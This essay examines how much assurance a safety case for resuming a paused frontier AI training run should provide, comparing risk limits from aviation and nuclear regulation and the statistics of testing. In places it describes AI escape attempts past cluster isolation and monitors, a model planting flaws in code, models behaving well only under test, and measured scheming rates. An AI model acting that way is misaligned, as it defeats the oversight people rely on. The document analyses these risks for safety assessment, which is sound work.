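# How Much Assurance a Frontier AI Safety Case Should Provide

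## What a safety case claims and what its readers must judge

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

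Suppose a developer has halted the training of a frontier model because of something the model did or may have become able to do, as OpenAI did twice in 2026. The engineers add safeguards and write a safety case for resuming. Someone else, perhaps a board, an outside reviewer or a regulator, must then decide whether the case is good enough. Wrongly accepting it could end in a catastrophe, while wrongly rejecting it would set the developer back by weeks and deprive the public of any good the model would have done. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for what it does). It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

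### Objective, argument, evidence and scope

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The objective is the condition the system must meet to count as safe enough, and the case's top-level claim is that the system meets it. The objective can be a risk threshold, which is a stated limit on the probability of a given harm, or a comparison, such as requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver. It can also be a capability threshold, a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards and serves as a proxy for risk that can't be measured directly. The argument breaks the objective down into smaller claims that together imply it. The evidence is the observable facts that support those claims, such as test results, expert judgements and records of how a team works. The scope lists the conditions under which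 the safety case holds.

An invented case for resuming a training run might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Objective | Over the next 60 days of training, the probability that the model causes more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage stays below 1 in 100,000. |
| Argument | During training the model can do such harm only by acting on computers outside the training cluster. The cluster's isolation keeps it from reaching them. If the isolation fails, a monitor alerts staff, who halt the run before serious damage follows. |
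| Evidence | Security specialists made 400 attempts to get out of the cluster, using the model as their tool, and all failed. The monitor caught 97 of 100 planted escape attempts. In drills, staff stopped the run within a minute. |
| Scope | This model, this cluster, no live internet connection, 60 days, and at most 20% more computing power than the run has used so far. Any change calls for a new case. |

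According to Buhl and colleagues, a reviewer has to check that the smaller claims imply the objective and that the evidence supports each claim. The invented case is weak on both counts. The smaller claims do not quite imply the objective, because the model could do harm without leaving the cluster, for instance by planting a flaw in code that an engineer later copies elsewhere. The evidence is weak because people wrote the 100 planted escape attempts, and a capable model might try something that resembles none of them. Each of these problems is what safety engineers call a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a step, a piece of evidence or the conclusion. The developer has to answer defeaters, because the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

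Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older field of safety engineering, think that most writing on AI safety cases starts too late in a system's life. Engineers judge an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, with testing as only one step among many. By the same reasoning, someone reviewing a paused training run should see more than new tests of the halted model. They should also learn what in the training caused the trouble and what the developer has changed. Buhl and colleagues also recommend building the case during development and revising it after release, so the two groups disagree less about the principle than about how much of the work should happen during development.

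### Types of argument

Developers can argue for an objective in different ways, which Buhl and colleagues classify using an earlier paper by Clymer and colleagues. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause the harm even if it tried. In a control argument, like the invented case above, the developer claims that safeguards would stop the model. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not try to cause the harm, even if it could. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have checked the model.

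Developers have had most practice with inability arguments, because they already test their models for dangerous abilities. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on these arguments, and expected the arguments to stop working as models improved. That may have already happened for some kinds of harm. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra might meet the company's own "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity capability. Once a model passes such a threshold, its developer has to show that safeguards work or that the model has no inclination to do harm. In 2024 there were no well-established methods for showing either. The second claim is especially hard to support with behavioural tests, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.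 A wrong argument can also lead to more damage at this stage, because the model has more dangerous abilities.

### Risk level, confidence and rigour

People who ask "how safe is safe enough?" are usually asking three questions at once. The first is how much risk is tolerable. A decision-maker's risk tolerance is the amount of risk, in severity and probability, that he or she will accept. No test of a model can settle it, because it depends on what is at stake and for whom. The second is how confident a reader must be that the risk is below that level, which depends on the evidence. The third is how rigorous the work behind the case must be, which depends on the system's criticality, or how serious its failure would be.

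A risk threshold specifies only how much risk is tolerable. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a probability of at least 1 in 10 million per year of an event that causes at least 1,000 deaths. That figure is the same whether a reader is almost certain that the system stays below it or thinks there is only a 50% chance. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask developers to explain, as part of the argument, how confident they are in each claim and in the objective.

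It is easy to assume that the lower risk figure makes the stronger claim. Take two statements about the yearly probability of a catastrophe:

- "We are 95% confident that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year."
- "We are 60% confident that the risk is below 1 in a million a year."

The 95% statement leaves a 5% chance that the unknown yearly risk, *r*, is 1 in 10,000 or higher, and the 60% statement leaves a 40% chance that *r* is 1 in a million or higher. Neither statement specifies how much higher *r* could be.

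Suppose a reviewer gives a 60% chance that *r* is 1 in 10 million and a 40% chance that it is 1 in 100. The reviewer can sign the 60% statement but not the 95% statement, because they are only 60% confident that *r* is below 1 in 10,000. Their average estimate of *r* is 0.6 × 0.0000001 + 0.4 × 0.01, or about 1 in 250 a year. A colleague gives a 95% chance that *r* is 1 in 20,000 and a 5% chance that it is 1 in 1,000. The colleague can sign only the 95% statement, because they have no confidence that *r* is below 1 in a million. Their average estimate is 0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 1 in 10,000 a year, which is some forty times lower than the reviewer's.

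The order reverses if the reviewer's 40% is at 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100. The average then falls to about 4 in a million, far below the colleague's, and the reviewer can sign both statements. So neither statement implies the other, and their figures are not enough to tell which describes the safer system. That depends on how high the risk is in the part of the probability that each statement leaves open, which matters most for a catastrophe.

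Which statement is more useful also depends on how much risk the reader will accept. The 95% statement is more useful to someone who will accept a risk of 1 in 10,000. It is little help to someone who will accept only 1 in 100,000, because the whole 95% might fall on risks between those two figures. The 60% statement gives that person at least 60% confidence that the risk is within their limit.

The averages already combine risk and confidence, which is a good reason to rely on them alone when somebody must decide today. But they don't show what further work could achieve. The reviewer whose average is 1 in 250 thinks the system is either very safe or very dangerous, and should badly want an investigation that could establish which before the run resumes. Another reviewer might reach the same average from a firm belief that the risk is 1 in 250. That reviewer would learn much less from waiting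 and needs a better safeguard instead.

Rigour concerns the work itself. In the invented case, it would determine whether outsiders repeat the break-out attempts, whether a separate team looks for defeaters, and whether anyone inspects the monitor's code instead of relying on the developer's report of its score. In other industries, engineers often set the required rigour through safety integrity levels. They assess the risk, derive a target level from it, and work out how much a safeguard must reduce the risk and how to achieve that. Carmakers have a version of this in the international standard ISO 26262. Feakins and colleagues see a rough counterpart in the levels that AI developers set for themselves, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels, though these aren't based on an industry standard. They also note that safety engineers have long had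 reservations about integrity levels.

A painstaking review may lower readers' confidence in a safety case by exposing how little the tests establish, while a superficial one may leave them too confident. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that people write only to confirm what they have already decided. OpenAI conceded that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity. But a frontier training run that could end in a catastrophe would seem to need at least that standard, based on criticality alone.

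### What counts as catastrophic harm

Catastrophic harm is death, injury or damage on a scale far beyond that of an ordinary accident, and where it begins is partly a matter of choice. California's legislature made one such choice in SB 53, which became law in September 2025. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or in causing property losses of more than $1 billion. The harm has to arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

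- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

New York now uses the same figures and the same list. Its original law used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 or more people or at least $1 billion, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An amendment brought the definition into line with California's. The governor signed it on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE)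 Act*, a fall in share value does not count as property damage.

Both definitions cover the development of a model as well as its release, so they apply to a decision to resume training. Both specify how severe the harm must be, but neither states a probability or otherwise quantifies "material". Each large developer chooses its own capability thresholds in the framework that the laws require it to publish.

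Researchers have tended to set the threshold for harm much higher. Buhl and colleagues refer to tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or serious disruption of the social and political order. Clymer and colleagues refer to thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The choice of threshold changes the meaning of any numerical limit. Every event that kills 10,000 people also kills more than 50, but most events that kill more than 50 kill far fewer than 10,000. Keeping the annual probability of the statutory kind of harm below 1 in a million is therefore at least as demanding as keeping only the larger kind below that figure, and probably much more so.

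Feakins and colleagues doubt that a severity line helps in deciding which faults a safety case should cover. Their example is goal misspecification, in which developers train a model towards a target that doesn't capture what they wanted. They ask whether this becomes a hazard only once it could cost billions of dollars, and who decides. They define a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. These definitions suggest that the severity line can limit the top-level claim without limiting the search for hazards. A small fault then belongs in the case if someone can trace a path from it to a catastrophe.

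### Inherent, residual and marginal risk

A developer that reports a low risk may be measuring it at any of several points. Inherent risk is the risk before any safeguards are applied, and residual risk is what remains after all of them are. If the invented training run had an inherent risk of 1 in 1,000 and the safeguards prevented 99 of every 100 catastrophes, the residual risk would be 1 in 100,000.

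Some residual risk nearly always remains, and in safety engineering a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or reduce it further. Feakins and colleagues give an example from work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. A training method called deliberative alignment cut scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend, from over 10% to under 1%. The developer may accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. However, those percentages describe how models behaved in tests, and deriving a probability of catastrophe from them would require a further argument.

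The usual practice of weighing probability against severity is hard to apply when the possible harm includes human extinction. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity looks infinite, so even a negligible probability seems intolerable. They turn to the British rule known as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), under which the risk owner must keep reducing risk until the money, time and effort needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

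Marginal risk is the risk that a system adds to a chosen baseline. Suppose that the residual risk of releasing a model is 10 in a million a year, all of it from people who would use the model to build a weapon, and that in nine cases out of ten they would have succeeded without it. The marginal risk is then 1 in a million a year. SB 53 includes a test of this kind, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that the public can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots). A developer therefore cannot cite a rival's model as the other source, although people disagree about whether rivals' models belong in the baseline.

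The choice of baseline may matter less for a paused training run. An attacker who cannot use one model may turn to another, but the harm done by a model that breaks out of its developer's computers would not have happened had the run stayed paused. Nearly all of the residual risk from a breakout is therefore marginal too.

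## Numerical limits on catastrophic risk

California's and New York's laws define how much harm counts as a catastrophe but set no limit on its probability. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and ships have set numerical limits of this kind for decades. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) reviewed those limits in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* to see what AI developers and their regulators could use.

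### The aviation and nuclear limits

The best-known limit from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), published in 1988, is that a failure condition that would prevent an aircraft's "continued safe flight and landing" should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The limit applies to each such condition separately, regardless of how many people are on board. If all the aircraft of one type together fly 10 million hours a year, a single failure condition exactly at the limit would occur about once a century, and a hundred such conditions would together bring down about one aircraft a year.

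European certification guidance for large aeroplanes traces the limit of 1 in a billion per flight-hour to accident records. Serious accidents had been happening about once per million flight-hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they limited the probability of a serious accident from all system failures combined to 1 in 10 million per flight-hour. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and allowed each a hundredth of the total, or 1 in a billion.

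British nuclear regulators call the risk that a plant kills a given member of the public "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 a year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between these limits, the operator must keep reducing the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The ALARP rule grew out of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act of 1974, and American nuclear regulators and the international shipping industry have since adopted it. Critics find it vague and say that it makes firms too cautious and stifles innovation. In its favour, it requires the operator of a plant at 1 in 50,000 to keep looking for improvements even though the risk is already below the upper limit.

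The nuclear figures came from comparisons with other risks, not from a record of nuclear accidents. Britain's Health and Safety Executive reviewed the risks that people already accept in common activities such as driving, and American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. According to Koessler and colleagues, most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries, which may be why so many use 1 in a million a year for the death of an individual. Few have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis, but the shipping industry is an exception. It used aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, to work out how much benefit should outweigh one expected death, and it measured benefit by airlines' revenues.

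A limit on individual risk would be poorly suited to human extinction. If AI had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone, each person on Earth would face a risk that British nuclear regulators regard as broadly acceptable. Yet the expected toll would be about 8,000 deaths a year, and if the catastrophe happened, everyone would die at once.

### Stricter limits for larger accidents

Many regulators therefore set a second, "societal" limit on accidents that kill groups of people, and some make it much stricter as the number of deaths grows. The Dutch nuclear rule allows an accident that kills 10 × *N* people a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 divided by *N*². That works out as follows:

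| Deaths in one accident | Tolerated probability per year | Expected deaths per year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |

Each tenfold rise in deaths cuts the tolerated probability a hundredfold. If only the number of deaths mattered, a tenfold cut would be enough, because a thousand accidents with one death each would be as bad as one accident with a thousand. Koessler and colleagues justify the steeper rule on the grounds that either the limit or the risk estimate may be wrong, and the margin for error should be wider where the harm is larger and harder to undo. A large accident can also destroy a community that would have recovered from the same number of scattered deaths. Regulators who underestimate the risk of small accidents will find out within a few years and can tighten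 the rule, but nobody would be left to correct it after an extinction.

Another drawback of simply multiplying probability by severity is that a regulator who classifies systems by the product may put an extreme but improbable harm in the "minimal risk" category, as *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows. One alternative is to assess severity first and estimate probability only where the harm could be bad enough. Another is to set a separate limit for each band of severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers six such bands, from small disruptions to threats to civilisation, with the top of each band roughly 34 to 233 times higher than the top of the one below.

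Regulators set widely different limits on the probability of catastrophic accidents. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, British authorities accept an annual probability of 1 in a million in the transport of dangerous substances, while Swiss authorities accept only 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels. The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched uses a limit of 1 in 10 million a year for at least 1,000 deaths, which is within this range but a hundred times laxer than the Dutch limit of 1 in a billion.

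None of these rules works for extinction risk. The Dutch formula was written with reactors in mind, and applying it to 8 billion deaths gives a tolerated probability of about 1 in 64 billion trillion a year. No test or argument could show that any technology meets that limit.

### Proposals for AI

Koessler and colleagues propose a method for applying risk thresholds to AI, but they don't propose a figure. In their example, the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points, and they leave these values blank. Once someone has chosen the values, the developer maps the ways a model could lead to the harm, works out how capable the model would have to be for the risk to exceed the threshold, and sets a capability threshold at that point.

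An example with invented numbers shows how a developer could derive a capability threshold from a risk limit. Suppose the limit for a biological attack killing more than 10,000 people is 1 in a million a year, and 20 groups a year would attempt one. A model that only finds and summarises papers raises each group's chance of success by 1 in 100 million. That adds 1 in 5 million to the yearly risk, which is within the limit. A model that can also work out why a laboratory procedure failed raises each group's chance by 1 in a million. That adds 1 in 50,000, which is 20 times the limit. The developer would therefore set its threshold somewhere below this troubleshooting ability and test its models for it, which is much easier than estimating the risk afresh for every model.

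Every number in that calculation is a guess, though, so Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them. Until risk estimates improve, they would base decisions mainly on capability thresholds. A developer whose risk estimate exceeded the limit might still have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

Berkeley's *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) states its limits in words rather than numbers. It would treat a model as intolerable if it were "substantially more useful" for making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than baseline sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. Raman, Madkour and colleagues hope that others will add explicit risk tolerances and estimates of likelihood. Their main contribution is guidance on how much room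 to leave for error. For example, they suggest a threshold halfway to the level of a human expert for a model whose weights anyone will be able to download.

Raman and colleagues also distinguish between two ways of comparing a test result with a threshold. Suppose that a model raises novices' success rate at a dangerous task by an average of 4 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 9, and that the threshold is 6. The model passes if the developer compares the average with the threshold, but fails if the developer uses the upper end of the interval. They say that developers should test further with a larger sample when the interval overlaps the threshold. A developer could adopt this modest request even if it never estimated the probability of a catastrophe.

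Collman, Rogero and Brewer are much less patient with developers in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series whose authors speak only for themselves. They read the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, dated between December 2023 and March 2025. None stated how much residual risk the company would accept or included a plan for estimating it. They contrast this with nuclear power, where operators are legally required to understand a plant so well, and build in so many overlapping safeguards, that it can often recover even from several unprecedented failures. They also point to NASA, which frequently publishes its estimates of the risk of catastrophic failure and the thresholds at which it would halt.

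Collman and colleagues don't suggest a limit either, and their comparison with nuclear power contains no figures. They want each developer to publish the total risk it expects to cause, how reliable it thinks its safeguards are, how much residual risk it would accept, and how it arrived at these numbers. They think superintelligent AI built with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster, so they expect honest figures to count against the developers. But more optimistic readers could make the same request, since a developer with good reasons for thinking the risk is low would benefit from showing those reasons.

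Developers had changed little by the time of later reviews. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 0% for stating its risk tolerance fully in numbers and 0% for stating it partly in numbers. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (April 2026) that developers still mostly used capability thresholds instead of limits on risk. They listed the choice of acceptance criteria as an unsolved problem and deliberately proposed no solution.

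Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, said that the extinction risk humanity would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year", and that it should be comparable to the background risk from asteroids or lower. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes this from testimony he gave on December 2, 2025, ahead of the trial between Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Russell also argues that the limit for extinction should be lower than the one for nuclear meltdowns. People tolerate a meltdown risk of 1 in a million a year, he says, because they can see what they gain from nuclear power and engineers can put numbers on its protections.

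Neither argument strongly supports a limit of 1 in 100 million. Russell's figure for extinction is only a hundred times lower than his figure for a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more than a hundred times as many people. The nuclear comparison therefore supports a much stricter limit than the one he proposes. The asteroid comparison doesn't show that the risk is acceptable, because nobody chose to accept it and governments pay astronomers to look for ways to reduce it. It is more useful as a measure of scale, since at Russell's limit AI would add about as much extinction risk as asteroids already pose.

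Russell's limit is far below what many AI researchers believe the risk to be. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. Such estimates usually give the total risk over many years, so comparing them with an annual limit requires converting them to a yearly rate. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 20 years is about 0.5% a year, roughly half a million times Russell's limit. Even if the researchers were overestimating the risk a thousandfold, the actual risk would still be about 500 times the limit.

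### From a limit to a developer's share

With 8 billion people alive, an annual extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 means 800,000 expected deaths a year. Russell's 1 in 100 million means 80. These figures are averages that reflect a small chance of AI killing everyone, not a number of people it would kill each year. Over a century, the chance of extinction adds up to about 1% at 1 in 10,000 a year, and about 1 in a million at 1 in 100 million a year.

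Calculating expected deaths also shows how demanding ALARP would be for this kind of risk. Suppose society values preventing one expected death at $10 million, and the extinction risk from AI is 1 in a million a year. A safeguard that halved this risk would prevent 4,000 expected deaths a year, which is worth $40 billion. Developers would have to adopt the safeguard unless it cost grossly more than that each year. If the risk were at Russell's limit, halving it would be worth $400 million a year, which a large developer might still have to pay.

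A limit for the whole of society doesn't specify how much risk each developer may create. Suppose a government sets the limit at 1 in 10,000 a year, and there are five frontier developers, each of which might cause extinction through four types of threat: biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Dividing the limit equally gives each developer 1 in 50,000 a year, or 1 in 200,000 for each type of threat. Under Russell's limit, the same division gives each developer 1 in 2 billion for each type of threat.

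Adding up the shares can't understate the total risk from the listed threats, because the chance that at least one of 20 disasters happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however they are connected. But the division leaves nothing for unlisted threats, or for disasters that two developers' models cause together but neither would cause alone. A cautious government would reserve part of the limit for these. It would also have to decide what to do when a sixth developer arrives, because an equal division would cut every share from 5 to about 4.2 in a million, including the shares of developers whose models are already in use.

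The shares need not be equal, or even separate. The FAA used to limit the risk from each of three hazards of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast) to 30 in a million. In 2016 it replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which left the total about the same and simplified licensing. An operator with a clean-burning rocket could then run a slightly higher risk of debris. Likewise, an AI developer whose model was useless for making weapons could allot more of its 1 in 50,000 limit to cyberattacks. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is little research on whether the usual ways of adding up risks work for frontier AI. It is also unclear whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable.

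The unit matters just as much. Suppose that each developer trains four new models a year in ten training runs, counting the runs that it abandons or repeats, and uses its whole allowance each time. The share of 5 in a million then leads to very different totals:

| What the share applies to | Total extinction risk per year | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Each year | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
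| Each model | 1 in 2,500 | 3.2 million |
| Each training run | 1 in 1,000 | 8 million |

A developer could also evade a limit per run by splitting a long run in two and claiming a second allowance. A yearly limit prevents this but requires the developer to keep a running total of the risk. A developer that paused a run in September after using most of its allowance might have to wait until January to resume, even with much better safeguards. A yearly limit can also miss slow harms. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months as a convenient period for AI, but point out that a group might take several years to develop a biological weapon with a model's help, so the attack would fall outside the period. A limit per model could cover everything the model ever does, but that period has no end if the model's weights are public.

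Choosing a unit of risk is easier in aviation because the danger grows with hours flown, which airlines log. Nobody has shown that the danger from AI grows in proportion to any measure as simple, such as runs, months or computing power.

### Arguments for and against numbers

If a developer expresses the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can compare them and decide which should get the next million dollars of safety work. Developers that set capability thresholds without estimating risk may unintentionally accept far more danger in one field than in another. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would provide this benefit even without a numerical limit.

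Announcing a limit makes a developer more accountable, because the developer must then either keep to it or explain why it didn't. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, prefers capability thresholds for now, but even its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that decisions may become ad hoc without thresholds set in advance. A company that has already spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to judge the model's risk acceptable, however high it is.

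A numerical limit also makes it harder for standards to slip unnoticed. Suppose that each new model is 50% riskier than the last, and that reviewers judge each one "about as safe as its predecessor". After ten models the risk has grown almost sixtyfold, although no single step looked alarming. If the limit were a fixed number, reviewers would eventually notice the increase, provided the estimates were honest.

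A company that can't raise its risk limit may lower its risk estimate instead, and an uncertain estimate leaves plenty of room for that. Koessler and colleagues suggest bringing in outside assessors and breaking the estimate into parts. One group of experts might judge how much a model helps someone plan a biological attack, while other groups judge how much it helps with acquiring, growing, preparing and releasing the agent. No group would then know how its answer affected the total. This would make deliberate manipulation harder, but it wouldn't help if all the groups overlooked the same thing.

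Ziosi and colleagues warn of false precision, since a single score can hide the uncertainty behind it. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess to the nearest power of ten is more useful than none, because a 20% chance of disaster calls for different decisions from a 2% or a 0.2% chance. They are right about probabilities this large, but their argument is less convincing for the shares worked out above, where a developer would have to tell 5 in a million from 50 in a million.

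Some people doubt that limits from other industries can carry over to frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators had empirical data and understood well how aircraft fail, while frontier AI has little history and may fail in unprecedented ways. This is a strong objection to copying aviation's limit, which regulators derived from accident rates, but a weaker objection to limits in general. The British nuclear limits rest on the risks that people accept elsewhere in life, and society can decide how much danger to accept from a technology before anyone knows how dangerous it is. However, the missing records could make it difficult or impossible to show that a developer has met the limit.

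Collman and colleagues raise a different problem: the harms in most industries are bounded, in the way that a collapsing bridge can't kill a billion people. Feakins and colleagues noted that no probability of extinction seems low enough. Raman and colleagues come close to accepting this, because they call intolerable risks "absolute" and see no benefit that could justify them. But they also want a margin of safety below the intolerable level, where regulators could weigh risks against benefits. In practice that resembles the British nuclear bands, and somebody still has to decide where the intolerable region begins. A separate limit for extinction, like Russell's, also avoids infinities, because it caps the probability without requiring anyone to value the loss.

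Expected deaths don't include people who would never be born. If humanity could last another million years with 100 million births a year, extinction would prevent 100 trillion lives. At Russell's limit, the expected loss would be a million lives a year instead of 80. Koessler and colleagues mention the value of future generations only in passing, as one of the difficult moral judgments behind any limit. Philosophers disagree about whether failing to create a person is a loss to anyone, and those who think it isn't can keep the figure of 80. Others should want a much stricter limit for extinction than for a disaster that kills nine people in ten, because survivors could rebuild.

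A count of expected deaths also leaves out AI's benefits. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that getting a more capable model a year sooner would prevent 1% of those deaths, or 600,000, through better medicine. If we count only people alive today, the earlier model would be worth an extinction risk of up to about 1 in 13,000. Russell's limit is about 7,500 times stricter. A society that followed it would let 600,000 people die to avoid a 1 in a million chance of extinction, or 8,000 expected deaths.

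Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators should weigh benefits when they set a limit, not each time a developer reaches it. Otherwise a developer could always argue for an exception by promising a benefit such as a medical cure. They admit that benefits will be harder to weigh for AI than for shipping, because a company's revenue may never reflect the value of a scientific discovery. A pause also postpones most of a model's benefits rather than destroying them, and the developer can use the time to reduce the risk. The lives lost to the delay should therefore be compared with the risk that the delay removes, which may be much smaller than the total risk of going ahead.

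The two omissions have opposite effects. If the 100 trillion future people count as much as those alive today, and the earlier model still saves 600,000 lives, the highest risk worth accepting falls from 1 in 13,000 to 6 in a billion, a little below Russell's 10 in a billion. His limit is about right for someone who gives future people full weight and expects large benefits from speed, but far too strict for someone who counts only people alive today.

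## Whether a numerical limit can be shown to be met

A limit such as Russell's is of little use unless someone can check whether a developer has met it. The most direct way is to run the system many times and count the failures.

### Counting clean trials

Suppose that a safeguard fails with the same unknown probability *p* in every trial, and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see no failures can rule out any *p* that would have made such a clean record very unlikely. If "very unlikely" means a chance below 5%, the highest *p* they can't rule out satisfies

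(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small *p*, the left-hand side is almost exactly e^(−*pn*), so *pn* is about −ln 0.05, or 3.0. At 95% confidence, the upper bound on *p* is therefore about 3/*n*. Showing that a failure probability is below 1 in a million takes about 3 million trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

In the invented case for resuming a training run, specialists made 400 attempts to break out of the cluster, and all failed. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance of success per attempt could be as high as 1 in 133. The case's objective was a risk below 1 in 100,000 over 60 days. To show this by direct testing, the developer would have to complete 300,000 runs of that length without a catastrophe. Showing that the annual limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, 1 in 10 million, is met would take 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

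### Results from software engineering

Engineers met the same problem when computers took over the controls of aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a 1 in a billion probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, or about one failure in 10 billion hours. Engineers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a single copy fail, and 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies. Such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

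One possible shortcut is to fit a curve to the falling failure rate as programmers fix the first bugs, then extrapolate to estimate when the rate will be low enough. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experiment in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to fewer than 1 in 1,000 after the sixth. The curve predicted that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

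*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the rare ones remain. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply count the old program's failure-free running as evidence for the repaired one. The same applies when a developer pauses a training run, fixes what went wrong and resumes. The fix may be good, but the repaired system has hardly any record of its own.

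Another shortcut is to stack several safeguards. Suppose three safeguards each pass 300 trials, which puts each one's failure probability below about 1 in 100. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is below about 1 in a million, and the developer needed only 900 trials. Butler and Finelli examined this idea for separately written programs that vote on each output. They found that nobody could establish independence by experiment at such low failure rates, and that the arguments for assuming it were weak. If a single trick defeats all three safeguards once in 1,000 attempts, the combined failure probability is at least 1 in 1,000, however well each safeguard does in its own tests.

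Direct testing can work for a system that acts rarely and that engineers can test quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure during testing drops from over a million years to 16 days. An automatic shutdown switch for a training cluster might come close to these conditions, because it would rarely have to act and engineers could simulate thousands of emergencies a day. They would still have to make the simulations realistic and check each result.

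Evidence from outside the tests can also reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose a reviewer who has studied a safeguard's design thinks there is a 90% chance that it is sound and fails once in a billion trials, and a 10% chance that it has a flaw that makes it fail once in 10,000. A flawed safeguard would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without failing. After 30,000 clean trials, the reviewer's probability of a flaw drops from 10% to about half a percent. The reviewer can then be more than 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in a million, with a hundredth of the trials that the 3/*n* rule requires.

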